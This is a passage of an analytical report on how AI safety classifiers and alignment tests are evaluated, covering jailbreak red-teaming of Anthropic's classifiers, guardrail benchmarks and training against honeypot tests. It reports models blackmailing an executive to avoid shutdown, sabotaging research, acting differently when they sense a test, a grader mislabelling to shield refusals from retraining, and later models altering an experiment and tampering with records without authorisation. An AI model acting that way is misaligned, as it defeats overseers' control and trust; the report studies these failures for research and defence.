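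Sharma and colleagues read the most successful reports and concluded that participants had mostly exploited the rubric, collecting points for text of little practical use. In this way, red-teamers can overfit to a grader too. The participants also exposed a bug in the deployment software that sometimes let text through after the classifier had flagged it.

The prototype refused about 44% of ordinary Claude.ai traffic, which makes its robustness less impressive. In February 2025, Anthropic gave the public a week to try to get a more practical version to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Participants had more than 300,000 chat interactions with it. Of the 339 people who got past the first question, four got past all eight, and Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak. According to Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), each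 of the four needed at least 33 hours.

In the synthetic test, no single method got answers to all ten questions, which Sharma and colleagues took as a sign of protection against universal jailbreaks. The public demonstration had fewer questions and gave people feedback from an automatic grader, so it was easier in some respects. A synthetic test also measures how often a fixed collection of attacks succeeds, whereas human attackers change their approach after each failure and need only one that works. A success rate of 4.4% is therefore weak evidence of how long the defence will last.

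### Refusals of real users

The prototype's worst fault, a 44% refusal rate, had shown up in production traffic. Sharma and colleagues expanded the harmless part of the constitution, reset the thresholds and augmented the training data in more ways. With a CBRN constitution, the improved method refused about 1.74% of production traffic. With the narrower chemical-weapons constitution, it raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 randomly chosen Claude.ai conversations, so part of the fall from 44% came from blocking fewer subjects.

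Anthropic described the 0.38-point increase as not statistically significant. But the increase is 19 conversations, and adding a classifier can only add refusals. If both versions of the system handled the same 5,000 conversations, 19 extra refusals are consistent with a true increase of roughly 0.2 to 0.6 points, but not with zero.

The average also hides large differences between users. On 1,000 chemistry conversations from WildChat, the classifiers blocked 3.4% on top of the 3.6% that Claude itself refused. They wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU and 26% of those in GPQA, which are much more advanced. Sharma and colleagues attribute the 26% mainly to the classifiers' limited ability, since larger classifiers made fewer such mistakes at the same level of robustness. The constitution may also have contributed. Its harmless part deals mostly with everyday and school chemistry,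 so the synthetic data probably contained few harmless questions at GPQA's level.

Later models still wrongly refused specialists. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that in August 2026 the company cut that model's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false positives, while still barring dual-use work such as virology.

### The deployed version and its successor

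Anthropic first deployed the classifiers under its stricter safety standard with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes a constitution with three parts: prohibited uses, clearly permissible uses, and uses that are relevant to the threat but could be permissible. At first the classifiers covered only biological weapons. They were smaller than the ones in the public demonstration and had a lower target for false positives, so Anthropic warned that the deployed system might be less robust than the earlier red-teaming suggested.

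Further human testing revealed a flaw in the two-classifier design. The output classifier evaluated replies without the prompts, so it could miss harm that was clear only from the whole exchange. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the pair with one classifier that evaluates the prompt and reply together. This required 50% more compute, so they added a lightweight first stage that passes only suspicious exchanges to that classifier. In the final version, the first stage is a probe, a very small classifier that uses the guarded model's internal activations as input.

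Cunningham and colleagues compared the designs by counting high-risk vulnerabilities. An attack counted as one if it got the guarded model to answer more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

| System | Vulnerabilities / red-team queries | Rate per 1,000 queries | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 / 695,000 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
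| One classifier for the exchange | 2 / 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage exchange classifiers | 5 / 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe and exchange classifier | 1 / 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The final system has the lowest vulnerability rate, but the counts are small. If the first and last systems were equally vulnerable per query, a result at least this favourable to the last one would still occur about 15% of the time. The red-teaming programme also raised its rewards and added four questions between the second and third systems. Participants in the programme found no universal jailbreak for the two-stage system that matched an unguarded model's level of detail, but experts outside it found universal jailbreaks with substantial effort and automated tools.

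The final system refused 0.05% of requests in a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic. Anthropic called this an 87% drop from 0.38%, but the 0.38% came from a different system and a small sample. The drop is about a third when measured against Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the two-classifier design, which refused 0.073%. Both intermediate systems refused less than the final one. Cunningham and colleagues had set the thresholds of the first three systems using a 0.1% refusal rate on WildChat's public logs, and the refusal rates on real traffic were within a factor of three of that.

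Cunningham and colleagues compared classifiers during development on about 7,000 exchanges from red-teamers whose work was not in the training data. Separating the data by person is stricter than splitting it at random, because one person's attempts tend to resemble each other. But they also used the same set to choose how to weight two classifiers they combined, which made it a development set for that choice. This probably did little harm, because they were choosing a single number, equal weights did almost as well for the main combination, and people later made new attacks on the final system.

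Synthetic tests helped with many design choices, such as how much training data to use. But human attackers, real traffic or outside data revealed all the major faults described here. Cunningham and colleagues recommend regular human red-teaming for this reason, warning that relying only on synthetic benchmarks "can lead to overfitting on limited test cases".

### A nuclear classifier with a perfect record on harmless prompts

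Anthropic came closer to using one source for both classifier and test when it built a nuclear-weapons classifier with the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA). The agency supplied a list of risk indicators, which Anthropic turned into a classifier. Anthropic then used example prompts from the agency to generate hundreds of synthetic test prompts and ran them through the classifier. It refined the classifier in response to the agency's comments, repeating the cycle several times. This let the two organisations work together without exchanging classified information or users' conversations.

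Anthropic reported that the classifier detected 94.8% of the concerning prompts and raised no false alarms, for an overall accuracy of 96.2%. These figures imply that about 27% of the test prompts were harmless. With 500 prompts in total, that would be 135 harmless ones, and a classifier with a true false-alarm rate of 2.2% would still have a 5% chance of flagging none of them.

On real traffic, the classifier wrongly flagged some conversations about events in the Middle East that had brought nuclear weapons into the news. A fresh synthetic batch would probably not have revealed these errors, since neither the list of indicators nor the example prompts could cover future news. A second tool, which reviews several flagged conversations together, correctly classified these as harmless. Anthropic also had some evidence of detection from outside the development cycle. The classifier caught the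 concerning prompts that Anthropic's red-teamers sent during routine tests without knowing it was running.

### What a gap in the document costs

There is a good case for developing rules and data together. Random traffic contains almost no requests about chemical weapons, but developers can use a written list to generate as many examples as they want for every category they can think of. Outsiders can also read the list and object to it. This approach makes updates fast too. Anthropic says it can often fix a newly discovered vulnerability in 1 to 10 days by adjusting the classifiers.

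One fast way to repair a classifier is to have a language model write many variations of a discovered attack and retrain the classifier on them. Anthropic found that this substantially reduced the success of similar attacks but helped less against different ones. If the team also tests the repair on variations generated the same way, it will overestimate the benefit.

A simple calculation shows the cost of a gap in the document itself. Suppose the constitution covers a share c of the harmful requests that people really send. The classifier detects a share d₁ of the covered requests and d₀ of the others. A test written from the constitution estimates d₁, but true detection is c·d₁ + (1 − c)·d₀. In the notation of the first section, the distribution shift is

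S − R = (1 − c)(d₁ − d₀).

If c is 80%, d₁ is 95% and d₀ is 30%, the test shows a 95% detection rate, but the classifier detects only 82% of real harmful requests.

The gap matters less if the classifier generalises well beyond its categories, which makes d₀ close to d₁. In a related experiment, Sharma and colleagues removed the synthetic harmless examples from training, either all at once or one group of categories at a time, and kept the general pool of harmless text. Performance fell each time, and having the full set improved robustness by over 40%. They could detect the loss because their tests still included the removed categories.

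A team could do the same with harmful categories by leaving each one out of training in turn and testing on prompts from the full list. This would give a rough estimate of d₀. To estimate c, the team would need requests from people who have never read the constitution.

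## Public guardrail models tested on unfamiliar prompts

A guardrail model is a classifier that screens the inputs or outputs of another model. Several companies publish theirs, so outsiders can test them on prompts that weren't used to develop them. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) ran ten such models on 1,445 prompts, 1,300 from public collections and 145 new.

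Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B had the best overall accuracy, but it classified only 33.8% of the new prompts correctly, compared with 91.0% of the public ones. All nine models in Young's breakdown did worse on the new prompts. IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B had the smallest drop, at 6.5 percentage points. Young suspected that the models had overfitted to public benchmarks, possibly through contamination, and recommended judging guardrails mainly by how well they generalise.

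### A different mix of prompts

The rows of Young's dataset table add up to 1,545 prompts, but the stated total is 1,445. The counts in the error analysis suggest that Young listed 100 harmless prompts from the benchmark JailbreakBench but never scored them. In that case, the public set had 800 harmful and 500 harmless prompts (38% harmless), and the new set had 135 harmful and 10 harmless prompts (7% harmless).

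This difference lowers the accuracy of any guardrail that passes most prompts. Meta's LlamaGuard-3-8B passed 97.3% of harmless prompts and detected 21.8% of harmful ones. At those rates, its accuracy would have been 51% on the public prompts and 27% on the new ones. It actually scored 51.1% and 24.8%, so the change in mix explains nearly all of its 26-point gap.

Young's totals are detailed enough to calculate a detection rate for each set. The ranges below cover every possible result on the ten harmless new prompts.

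| Model | Accuracy gap (points) | Harmful public prompts detected | Harmful new prompts detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 57.2 | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 37.9 | 82–83% | 43–50% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 26.2 | 21–22% | 19–27% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 6.5 | 49–51% | 46–53% |

The mix of harmful and harmless prompts explains almost none of Qwen3Guard's gap, because that model was about equally accurate on both kinds of public prompt. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B has a small gap because it detected about half of the harmful prompts in each set. Random guessing would detect as many and have no gap. The model also got a third of the harmless prompts wrong, and in 11.1% of cases it answered the prompt instead of giving a verdict. A small gap is therefore a poor reason to choose a guardrail unless its detection and false-alarm rates are also good.

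### Why Qwen3Guard's detection fell

Qwen3Guard still lost 54 to 62 points in detection. Contamination is one possible cause, but the new prompts also differed from the public ones in several other ways.

About 700 of the 800 harmful public prompts came from two collections of jailbreaks. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a policy category for explicit attempts to override another model's instructions, so Qwen3Guard can flag many jailbreaks by their form, whatever they ask for. Only ten of the new prompts were such open attempts. Most of the others disguised a harmful request as an ordinary business, research or personal need, and Young designed them to be hard to detect.

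LlamaGuard-3-8B seems to have the opposite specialisation. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) reports that it detected 97.4% of direct harmful requests but only 28.9% of jailbreaks. This would explain its poor result on Young's public set. The choice of attacks can therefore largely determine which guardrail looks best.

Some labels are also debatable. Young's examples of prompts that a guardrail should block include a plea for a late refund and a question about which household chemicals are unsafe to mix. Young reported almost perfect agreement between the annotators of the new prompts (a kappa of 0.89), but they may have followed different rules from the guardrail's developers. For example, Qwen3Guard's published categories don't clearly forbid asking for a refund.

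Qwen3Guard can answer "controversial" as well as "safe" or "unsafe", but Young doesn't mention this third label when describing the scoring. If "controversial" was counted as safe, the results would understate detection most on prompts whose harm depends on context. The choice also has a large effect on other benchmarks. On OpenAI's 2022 moderation set, the 8B model's F1 is 68.8% if "controversial" counts as unsafe and 81.3% if it counts as safe. On Aegis, another public set, the corresponding figures are 91.4% and 76.0%. The Qwen Team's headline average of 90.0% over seven English prompt benchmarks uses the better option for each one. With either option used throughout, the average is about 86%, which is more relevant to a user who has to choose a setting in advance.

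### How much contamination could explain

Outsiders can't check whether Qwen3Guard's training data contains Young's public prompts, because *TRACE* (2026) lists the model's 1.19 million training examples as in-house data. Contamination does happen to guardrail models. *Baszta* (2026), which describes a Polish safety classifier, reports that the classifier's training corpus included a benchmark's test and adversarial splits, and excludes that benchmark from its results.

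But overlap doesn't always inflate a score much. In *HiveTraceGuard-Pro*, Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin (2026) audited their own small guardrail for Russian and English and found that 21.3% of the prompts in one English benchmark, Aegis-2.0, overlapped with the guardrail's training data. Removing the 199 exact matches changed F1 from 82.29% to 82.30%. Removing every prompt with at least 50% overlap lowered it only to 80.9%.

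Oblakov and colleagues also ran Qwen3Guard-8B on Russian prompts they had assembled privately, with harmful and harmless requests on the same subjects. It missed 8% of the harmful requests and wrongly flagged 3% of the harmless ones. Qwen3Guard can therefore do well on prompts it has probably never seen, at least when the prompts are undisguised. This makes the subtlety of Young's prompts a more likely explanation for the gap in Young's results than memorisation, although the two tests used different languages and kinds of request. Young acknowledges that the gap does not prove contamination and could reflect distribution shift or real differences in ability.

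### What a matched comparison would need

To isolate the effect of novelty, a test should use new prompts that resemble the public ones in every other respect. A researcher could draw a random sample of public prompts and have writers produce a new counterpart to each, with the same label, type of harm, length and degree of disguise. Raters who don't know which prompts are new would then check the labels against the guardrail's own policy and rate how disguised each request is. Each prompt would need enough of these ratings to avoid the matching bias that Engstrom and colleagues found in the ImageNet replication. Both sets should include plenty of harmless prompts, some of which look harmful.

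The researcher should report detection and false-alarm rates separately. Each set would need about 680 harmful prompts to give an 80% chance of identifying a drop in the detection rate from 90% to 85%. Young's new set had 135, which is enough to establish a drop of more than 50 percentage points but not to determine how much each of several causes contributed.

A second guardrail whose documented training set excludes the public prompts would serve as a control and help to identify memorisation. If its performance drops as much as Qwen3Guard's on the new prompts, those prompts are simply harder. Developers with access to the training data can test the effect of overlap directly. *StepGuard* (2026), which trained a guardrail for AI agents, removed training examples whose tools closely resembled those in the benchmarks, retrained the model and found no systematic loss.

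Such checks mainly address copied or closely similar material. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) separates direct contamination, where the training data contains the test items, from derivative contamination, where it contains their source material. Writing new prompts rules out only the direct kind, and a new prompt can still follow a familiar template.

Results on a reserved test set can be hard to interpret if it differs from the development sets. Oblakov and colleagues set aside 156 Russian dialogues before development and ran the finished guardrail on them once. It wrongly flagged 56% of the harmless replies, compared with 4% and 19% on two development sets, but missed 9% of the harmful requests, compared with 11% and 21%. All the reserved replies continued role-play from jailbreak attempts, so the unusual style probably caused many of the false alarms. But the researchers had also used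 the development sets to accept or reject changes, without recording how often, so it is unclear how much of the difference came from the style and how much from overfitting to those sets.

### Leaving out whole datasets

Fomin measured transfer between datasets by keeping whole datasets out of training. The study used 18 public datasets containing 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The datasets covered direct harmful requests, jailbreaks, malicious instructions hidden in emails and other documents, attempts to extract a password, and ordinary text. Fomin ran each prompt through a language model and trained a probe on the model's activations.

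Ordinary five-fold cross-validation shuffles all the prompts together and divides them into five parts. A classifier trains on four parts and is tested on the fifth, and each part takes a turn as the test set, so every dataset appears in both training and testing. In leave-one-dataset-out testing, the classifier trains on all the datasets except one and is tested on that one. Fomin merged two datasets that had the same password task, which left 17, and held out each in turn.

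The main measure was AUC (area under the ROC curve), the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen malicious prompt higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. With Llama-3.1-8B as the underlying model, AUC was 0.996 in cross-validation and 0.912 on unseen datasets, so the classifier misranked about 4 in 1,000 pairs in cross-validation and 88 in 1,000 on unseen datasets.

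Six of the datasets came with official test splits, on which the classifier's AUC was 0.997. A developer who tested it on fresh prompts from familiar sources would have found nothing wrong. In the notation of the first section, D − S was close to zero, and S − R was visible only on prompts from an unfamiliar source.

The gap appeared with all four language models:

| Language model | AUC, cross-validation | AUC, unseen datasets | Gap (points) |
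|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

The true gaps may be slightly larger. Fomin chose which layer of each model to use by comparing accuracy on the left-out datasets, so those datasets had some influence on the classifiers they were supposed to test.

However, part of each gap may come from pooling. A different classifier scored each left-out dataset, and the pooled AUC compares their scores as if they shared one scale. Two classifiers could each rank prompts well even if one typically gave malicious prompts a score of 0.1 and the other 0.7. The best thresholds for individual datasets ranged from 0.01 to 0.73. A developer who has to set one threshold for all traffic would still face this problem.

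The average also combines very different results across datasets. On harmless emails from the former energy company Enron, accuracy fell from 99.2% on the official test split to 82.6% when the whole dataset was left out of training, so the false alarm rate rose from 0.8% to 17.4%. On another mixed dataset, accuracy fell by only 1.2 points. Results also varied between language models. On a dataset of attacks that place malicious instructions in the output of an AI agent's tools, the classifier detected 98.9% of attacks with Llama-3.1-8B but none with Qwen-3.5-2B.

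### How a dataset's style becomes a shortcut

Five of the 17 datasets contained only harmless prompts and six contained only malicious ones. In these 11 datasets, any feature that identifies the source also identifies the correct label. On Fomin's data, a classifier that identified the source of every prompt and always gave that source's more common label would be 90% accurate, even if it could not detect harm.

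The Enron result shows how this could go wrong. Another dataset consists entirely of malicious emails, and a third contains mostly malicious prompts, some of them in emails. A classifier trained on all three can learn to tell Enron's style of email from the others. If Enron is left out, most emails in training are malicious, so the classifier may treat the email format as evidence that a prompt is malicious.

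Fomin trained a separate classifier to identify which dataset a prompt came from. It was right 96.6% of the time using features from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into a larger number of more interpretable features, and 89.1% of the time using the raw activations. Guessing would be right 5.6% of the time.

This proves the shortcut is available, but not that the safety classifier uses it. Fomin therefore looked at the 50 autoencoder features with the largest weights in a safety classifier. For 14 of them, leaving out one of the datasets at least halved the weight or reversed its sign. But deleting all the features identified this way changed AUC by only 0.1 points, apparently because other features carried similar information. Fomin does not claim that these features cause the gap. Single-class datasets don't fully explain it either, since accuracy also fell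 by an average of 12.5 points across five datasets with a more even mix of harmful and harmless prompts.

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, found more direct evidence by rewriting prompts. They trained each probe on one harmful and one harmless dataset, and the probes classified new prompts from the same datasets with over 98% accuracy. GPT-4o then replaced the harmful content of the malicious prompts with something innocent, keeping the grammar and length. The probes still flagged 63% to 92% of the results. When GPT-4o reworded these harmless versions without changing their meaning, the probes flagged at most 17%. The wording had influenced the probes more than the content, although GPT-4o may also have made the reworded prompts more like the harmless training data in other ways.

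The probes also reacted to individual words, as OpenAI's early moderation classifier did with "all immigrants". They wrongly flagged 40% to 80% of a set of harmless questions containing alarming words, such as "kill" in a question about stopping a computer program.

A simple word-counting classifier did nearly as well as the probes on familiar datasets, with accuracy between 84% and 100%. A policy team could run the same check on its synthetic prompts. If counting words can separate the harmful prompts from the harmless ones, a high score on them is weak evidence that a filter can recognise harm.

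### Remedies that failed

Fomin tried seven ways to improve accuracy on unseen datasets. The first six used Llama-3.1-8B and the last used Gemma-3-27B:

| Remedy | Change in accuracy on unseen datasets (points) |
|---|---|
| Penalising features that reveal the dataset | +0.4 |
| Removing the 16 directions that best identify the dataset | −1.75 |
| Giving small datasets more weight | −1.0 |
| A milder version of the same weighting | −0.5 |
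| Balancing types of attack | −0.8 |
| Balancing harmful and harmless prompts | 0.0 or −0.1 |
| Deleting 22 shortcut features | +0.7 |

Removing the 16 directions raised accuracy on the malicious emails by 21.4 points but lowered it on the attacks through an agent's tools by 34.4. Removing 16 random directions had almost no effect. Fomin argues that the signals for harm and for source partly overlap, so removing one also damages the other. The search for good settings was not exhaustive, particularly for the first remedy, whose results varied between runs.

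All seven remedies also used the same prompts, either changing their weights or hiding some of their features. None added new kinds of training data.

### Broader training with UniGuard

Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) added new kinds of data in *UNIGUARD*. They started with the smallest Qwen3Guard model, whose training data was mainly single prompts and replies, and with 1,000 safety cases from public datasets. A language model rewrote each case as a longer conversation, as logs of an AI agent using tools, and as logs of several agents working together. The rewrites and the original prompts and replies made up 8,482 training examples.

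They trained the model to classify each example and added two further objectives. One pulls together the model's internal representations of the same case in different formats. The other penalises confidence that doesn't match the model's reliability across those formats. They then tested the model on three benchmarks with unfamiliar formats or policies:

| Benchmark | F1 before | F1 after, classification only | F1 after, full method |
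|---|---|---|---|
| ATBench (agent logs in a new format) | 9.8% | 46.7% | 66.4% |
| PolicyGuardBench (agent logs with a policy) | 4.3% | 55.0% | 64.8% |
| DynaBench (interactions with a policy) | 56.7% | 65.5% | 74.9% |

The average gain was 45 points, and about 32 of those remained without the two extra objectives, so most of the improvement came from ordinary training on more varied data. Agent logs mattered most. Leaving out the single-agent logs lowered F1 by about 4 points on each of the first two benchmarks, while leaving out the single prompts had little effect.

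These gains look larger partly because the original model missed nearly every unsafe case on two of the benchmarks. On a test with equal numbers of safe and unsafe cases, a filter that flagged everything would have an F1 of 66.7%. Some of the improvement may therefore come from flagging more agent logs, whether or not they are unsafe, and F1 alone isn't enough to determine how much.

On eight standard tests of prompts and replies, the new model did no better than the old one, scoring 0.35 points lower on average. UniGuard is therefore evidence that training on more formats helps with unfamiliar formats, but not that it helps with new kinds of harm or with subtler requests like Young's. Pham and colleagues make no claim about new subject areas.

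Adding policies also helped only narrowly. When Pham and colleagues included data based on PolicyGuardBench's own training split, F1 rose by 5.5 points on that benchmark but by less than half a point on the other two. A policy team with 200 self-harm scenarios could likewise turn each one into a single message, a long conversation and an agent log. This would probably make its filter less sensitive to format, but if none of the original scenarios involves risk that emerges gradually, the new versions may not either.

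## Training against an alignment test at Anthropic and OpenAI

Pham and colleagues improved a guardrail model's results on unfamiliar formats by training it on more varied data. A developer who wants to correct a chatbot's own behaviour can similarly choose between training it on scenarios that closely resemble a test it failed and training it on more general material that they hope will also raise its score. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches at Anthropic, using the original test and a broader one.

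The original test consists of honeypot scenarios, constructed situations that give a model a chance to misbehave. In the best-known one, the model works as an assistant at a fictional company. It reads emails revealing that an executive is about to shut it down and is having an affair, which the model could use for blackmail. According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the same research, Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail up to 96% of the time. Two other scenarios give the model a chance to sabotage a competing AI's research or to frame a user for serious crimes.

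Kutasov and colleagues attribute the problem to Claude 4's safety training data, nearly all of which consisted of ordinary chats in which the model had no tools. They think that in situations the safety training doesn't cover, the model falls back on what it learned in pretraining, its initial training on a huge body of text that includes many stories about AIs turning on people. As evidence, they report that Claude Sonnet 4 sabotaged research much more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

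### Training on near copies of the test

The team first trained against the test. They had Claude write tens of thousands of new scenarios with the same structure, in which an assistant has a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it. They then collected Claude's responses, used a language model to discard those in which the assistant took the unethical option, and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on the remaining 10,000 or so.

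These examples all showed an assistant resisting a temptation very similar to those in the test, yet the average rate of misaligned behaviour across the three honeypot tests fell only from 22% to 15%. Filtering the responses with the preference model from Anthropic's ordinary training, which scores responses by how good people would find them, worked even less well.

Better responses helped much more. Kutasov and colleagues added instructions to the prompt when Claude generated the responses, then removed those instructions before training. The most effective instructions told Claude to think carefully about the role of AI agents, to be transparent, and to leave final decisions to humans. The resulting responses more often discussed the ethics of the situation instead of ignoring the unethical option. Training on them reduced the rate to about 3%, and a larger dataset of the same kind reduced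 it to about 1%. The team repeated some of these comparisons with 8,000 transcripts in every dataset and got similar results, so differences in dataset size don't explain the benefit of the added reasoning.

| Training data added to Claude Sonnet 4 | Tokens | Misaligned behaviour on the honeypot tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Honeypots, bad responses removed | 30 million | 15% |
| Honeypots, responses with ethical reasoning | 29 million | about 3% |
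| The same, with more data | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The broader test is Anthropic's automated alignment assessment, in which one language model acts as an auditor, inventing users, tools and tool results to probe another model for many kinds of misconduct. A language model then scores the transcripts. Kutasov and colleagues had not trained on this material. Training on honeypots did not reduce misaligned behaviour on an older version of the assessment.

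The training improved the score on everything that a generator of honeypots could write (S in the first section), but not the score on other situations. A fresh batch of synthetic honeypots would therefore have confirmed the improvement. Kutasov and colleagues consider such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much in general. They still think it is sensible for narrow faults, such as a weakness to one jailbreak, where the test covers nearly everything the developer wants to fix.

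### Three million tokens of advice

The dataset in the last row of the table looks quite different from the test, because a user faces the dilemma and Claude only gives advice. In an example the team picked at random, a security architect for a power grid asks whether automated defences should be allowed to affect a larger part of the network without human approval. Claude declines to name a figure, suggests ways to speed up approval, and says operations staff and senior management should be involved in the decision.

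Claude produced the dataset in several steps:

1. It read Anthropic's constitution for Claude, a long description of the character and values that the company wants Claude to have. (The constitutions behind the Constitutional Classifiers are separate documents about weapons.) It also read a summary of the behaviour that worried the researchers, and listed relevant principles.
2. For each principle, it invented situations in which a user needs help with a difficult problem, and drafted the prompts.
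3. It rewrote the prompts to remove signs of artificial writing, such as users who introduce themselves by name or give far more background than a real person would.
4. It answered each prompt with a relevant part of the constitution in view.
5. A new instance of Claude rewrote each answer to match the constitution more closely.

Leaving out step 3 raised the misalignment rate from 1% to 2%, a difference within the margin of error. Leaving out step 5 raised it to 19%, barely better than no training. The final rewriting of the answers was therefore essential, while the realism of the prompts made little difference. This result applies to training data, and test prompts still need to be realistic.

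Training on 3 million tokens of the advice data worked as well on the honeypot tests as training on 85 million tokens of honeypots. It also produced the lowest overall score for misaligned behaviour on the automated assessment. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that explaining why an action is right can teach a model more than showing it examples of right actions.

However, the advice and honeypot data differ in how their answers were produced as well as in the situations they describe. The advice answers went through a final rewriting, whereas the best honeypot responses came from temporary instructions. Since the rewriting made an 18-point difference, part of the advice data's advantage on the broader assessment may come from better answers. Training on honeypots with rewritten answers would help separate the two explanations.

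### Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5

Anthropic has also released models trained in both ways. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 are the only released models whose training included the synthetic honeypots. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* reports that the model took deceptive actions twice across about 52,000 prompts from the honeypot suite. According to its system card, Claude Opus 4.5 never trained on prompts resembling honeypots. It trained on users' dilemmas instead, and its rate of misaligned behaviour on the honeypot tests was also 0%.

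Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 have nearly identical honeypot scores, but Kutasov and colleagues found that Sonnet misbehaved far more often in situations unlike its training data. The finding fits their experiments, but the comparison isn't controlled, because Opus is a larger class of model and Anthropic had changed much else in its training. Training on honeypots also didn't prevent progress from other sources. Haiku 4.5 had the best overall result of any Claude model on the automated assessment until Opus 4.5 replaced it.

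Training on honeypots may also teach a model to recognise them. Sonnet 4.5 often remarked that it was probably being tested. It also did this during training, mostly in scenarios about high-stakes choices by AI agents. Anthropic suspected a link to its expanded safety training, which covered behaviour similar to that in some of the tests. This recognition had some effect on the results. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports that suppressing Sonnet 4.5's internal representations of being tested raised its blackmail rate from 0% to about 7%.

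Anthropic did not publish full results from the honeypot suite for Haiku 4.5. The *Claude Haiku 4.5 System Card* describes an almost perfect rate of good behaviour but concludes that evaluation awareness had "largely invalidated" the three scenarios. Anthropic's later account of its training methods nevertheless lists Haiku 4.5 as the first in a run of models with perfect scores.

When training Opus 4.5, Anthropic removed the parts of the process it suspected of encouraging evaluation awareness. An early version of the model mentioned tests less often, but by the end of training the rate had returned to about the level of Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic partly blames training that encouraged the model to think about the motives behind a prompt. Suppressing representations related to evaluation awareness in Opus 4.5 did not change its behaviour on two of the honeypot tests, but some of the interventions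 slightly increased blackmail. The effect seems weaker than in Sonnet 4.5, although the methods differed. Anthropic no longer uses the honeypot suite as its main evidence about this kind of misconduct.

*Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes two ways a model's behaviour can depend on the test. The model may have overfitted to regularities of the test, or it may deliberately act differently when it detects that it is being tested. Both look the same within the test, so a near-zero honeypot rate can't rule out either.

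### When an out-of-distribution test becomes a development set

The advice data resembles none of the honeypots, so the honeypots are out-of-distribution for a model trained on it. But they are also a development set, because the researchers used the honeypot scores to decide which data to keep.

Kutasov and colleagues say that trying many variants of their datasets was one of the most important parts of their work. They list eight sets of added instructions for the honeypot responses. They also varied the filters, the amount of data, the steps of the advice pipeline, and the style and mixture of training documents. They judged all these variants at least partly by the same honeypot tests.

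Luck with individual prompts can't explain the largest gains. If eight datasets all had a true misalignment rate of 15% and the test had 1,000 independent prompts, the best of the eight would score about 13.4% on average. Even the best of 100 would score about 12%, far above the 3% the team measured.

The small number of scenarios is a more serious limitation, because thousands of prompts based on three scenarios are far from independent. Suppose each of the eight datasets has an average rate of 15% across all the honeypot scenarios anyone could write, but its rate varies between scenarios with a standard deviation of 6 points. If these variations are independent, the best dataset will score about 10% on three scenarios, however many versions of each the team runs. Its apparent 5-point advantage would disappear on new scenarios. An effect of this size is far too small to explain a drop to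 3% or 1%, but it is large enough to make a ranking of similar datasets unreliable.

Kutasov and colleagues give several reasons to trust their results:

- Anthropic had pretrained the models used in most of the experiments before it published the blackmail scenario, so those models could not have learned about it from the published report.
- The advice and the training documents don't deal with the situations in the honeypots.
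- The advice data also improved results on the automated assessment.

The first reason doesn't apply to later models, whose pretraining data may well include discussions of the blackmail test. The second is weaker than it sounds. Although the advice contains no copies of the test, the researchers designed it to prevent the same behaviour. Their pipeline started from a summary of that behaviour, which was a willingness to take extreme action to advance the model's own interests.

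The automated assessment is the strongest of the three. It covers several hundred topics, so a dataset chosen because it happens to suit three scenarios should have no advantage on most of the others. But if researchers kept choosing datasets by its results, the assessment would gradually become a development set too. Anthropic already runs automated audits on unfinished models and uses the findings to decide what to investigate. The feedback restrictions described earlier for holdouts, such as reporting only whether a candidate passes, would slow the assessment's shift into a development set.

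Claude models write the training data, conduct the audits and score the transcripts, so all three steps may share the same blind spots. Lynch and colleagues demonstrated one possible form of this by asking models to label transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused an operator's instruction on ethical grounds. When the prompt warned that the label "non-compliant" would be used to train such refusals out of future models, Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label in 74.4% of cases. When the warning applied to the label "compliant" instead, it was wrong in 3.3%. Most judges from other companies had much lower error rates under the first warning. The researchers had selected transcripts about values that matter to Claude models, and Anthropic's normal scoring prompt may contain no such warning. But if a grader does share the tested model's bias, using it to score more transcripts won't reveal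 the problem.

Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that their tests cover a finite set of failures and that a score of 0% doesn't guarantee anything about other situations. They worked mainly with Sonnet- and Haiku-class models and have no systematic evidence about how the methods scale. They also can't fully explain why the methods work, and they don't expect the methods to stop a model from learning to cheat in training environments that reward cheating.

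The later models do fail in some new scenarios. Lynch and colleagues put models in charge of a fictional experiment that the AI had objected to. Claude Opus 4.5 blocked or altered the experiment without authorisation in 8 of 20 runs, and Opus 4.6 did so in 13 of 20, though both told the team. In another scenario, a company founder wants to hide a suspicious payment from investors. Opus 4.6 tampered with company records in 8 of 20 runs, and Opus 4.5 did so in 2.

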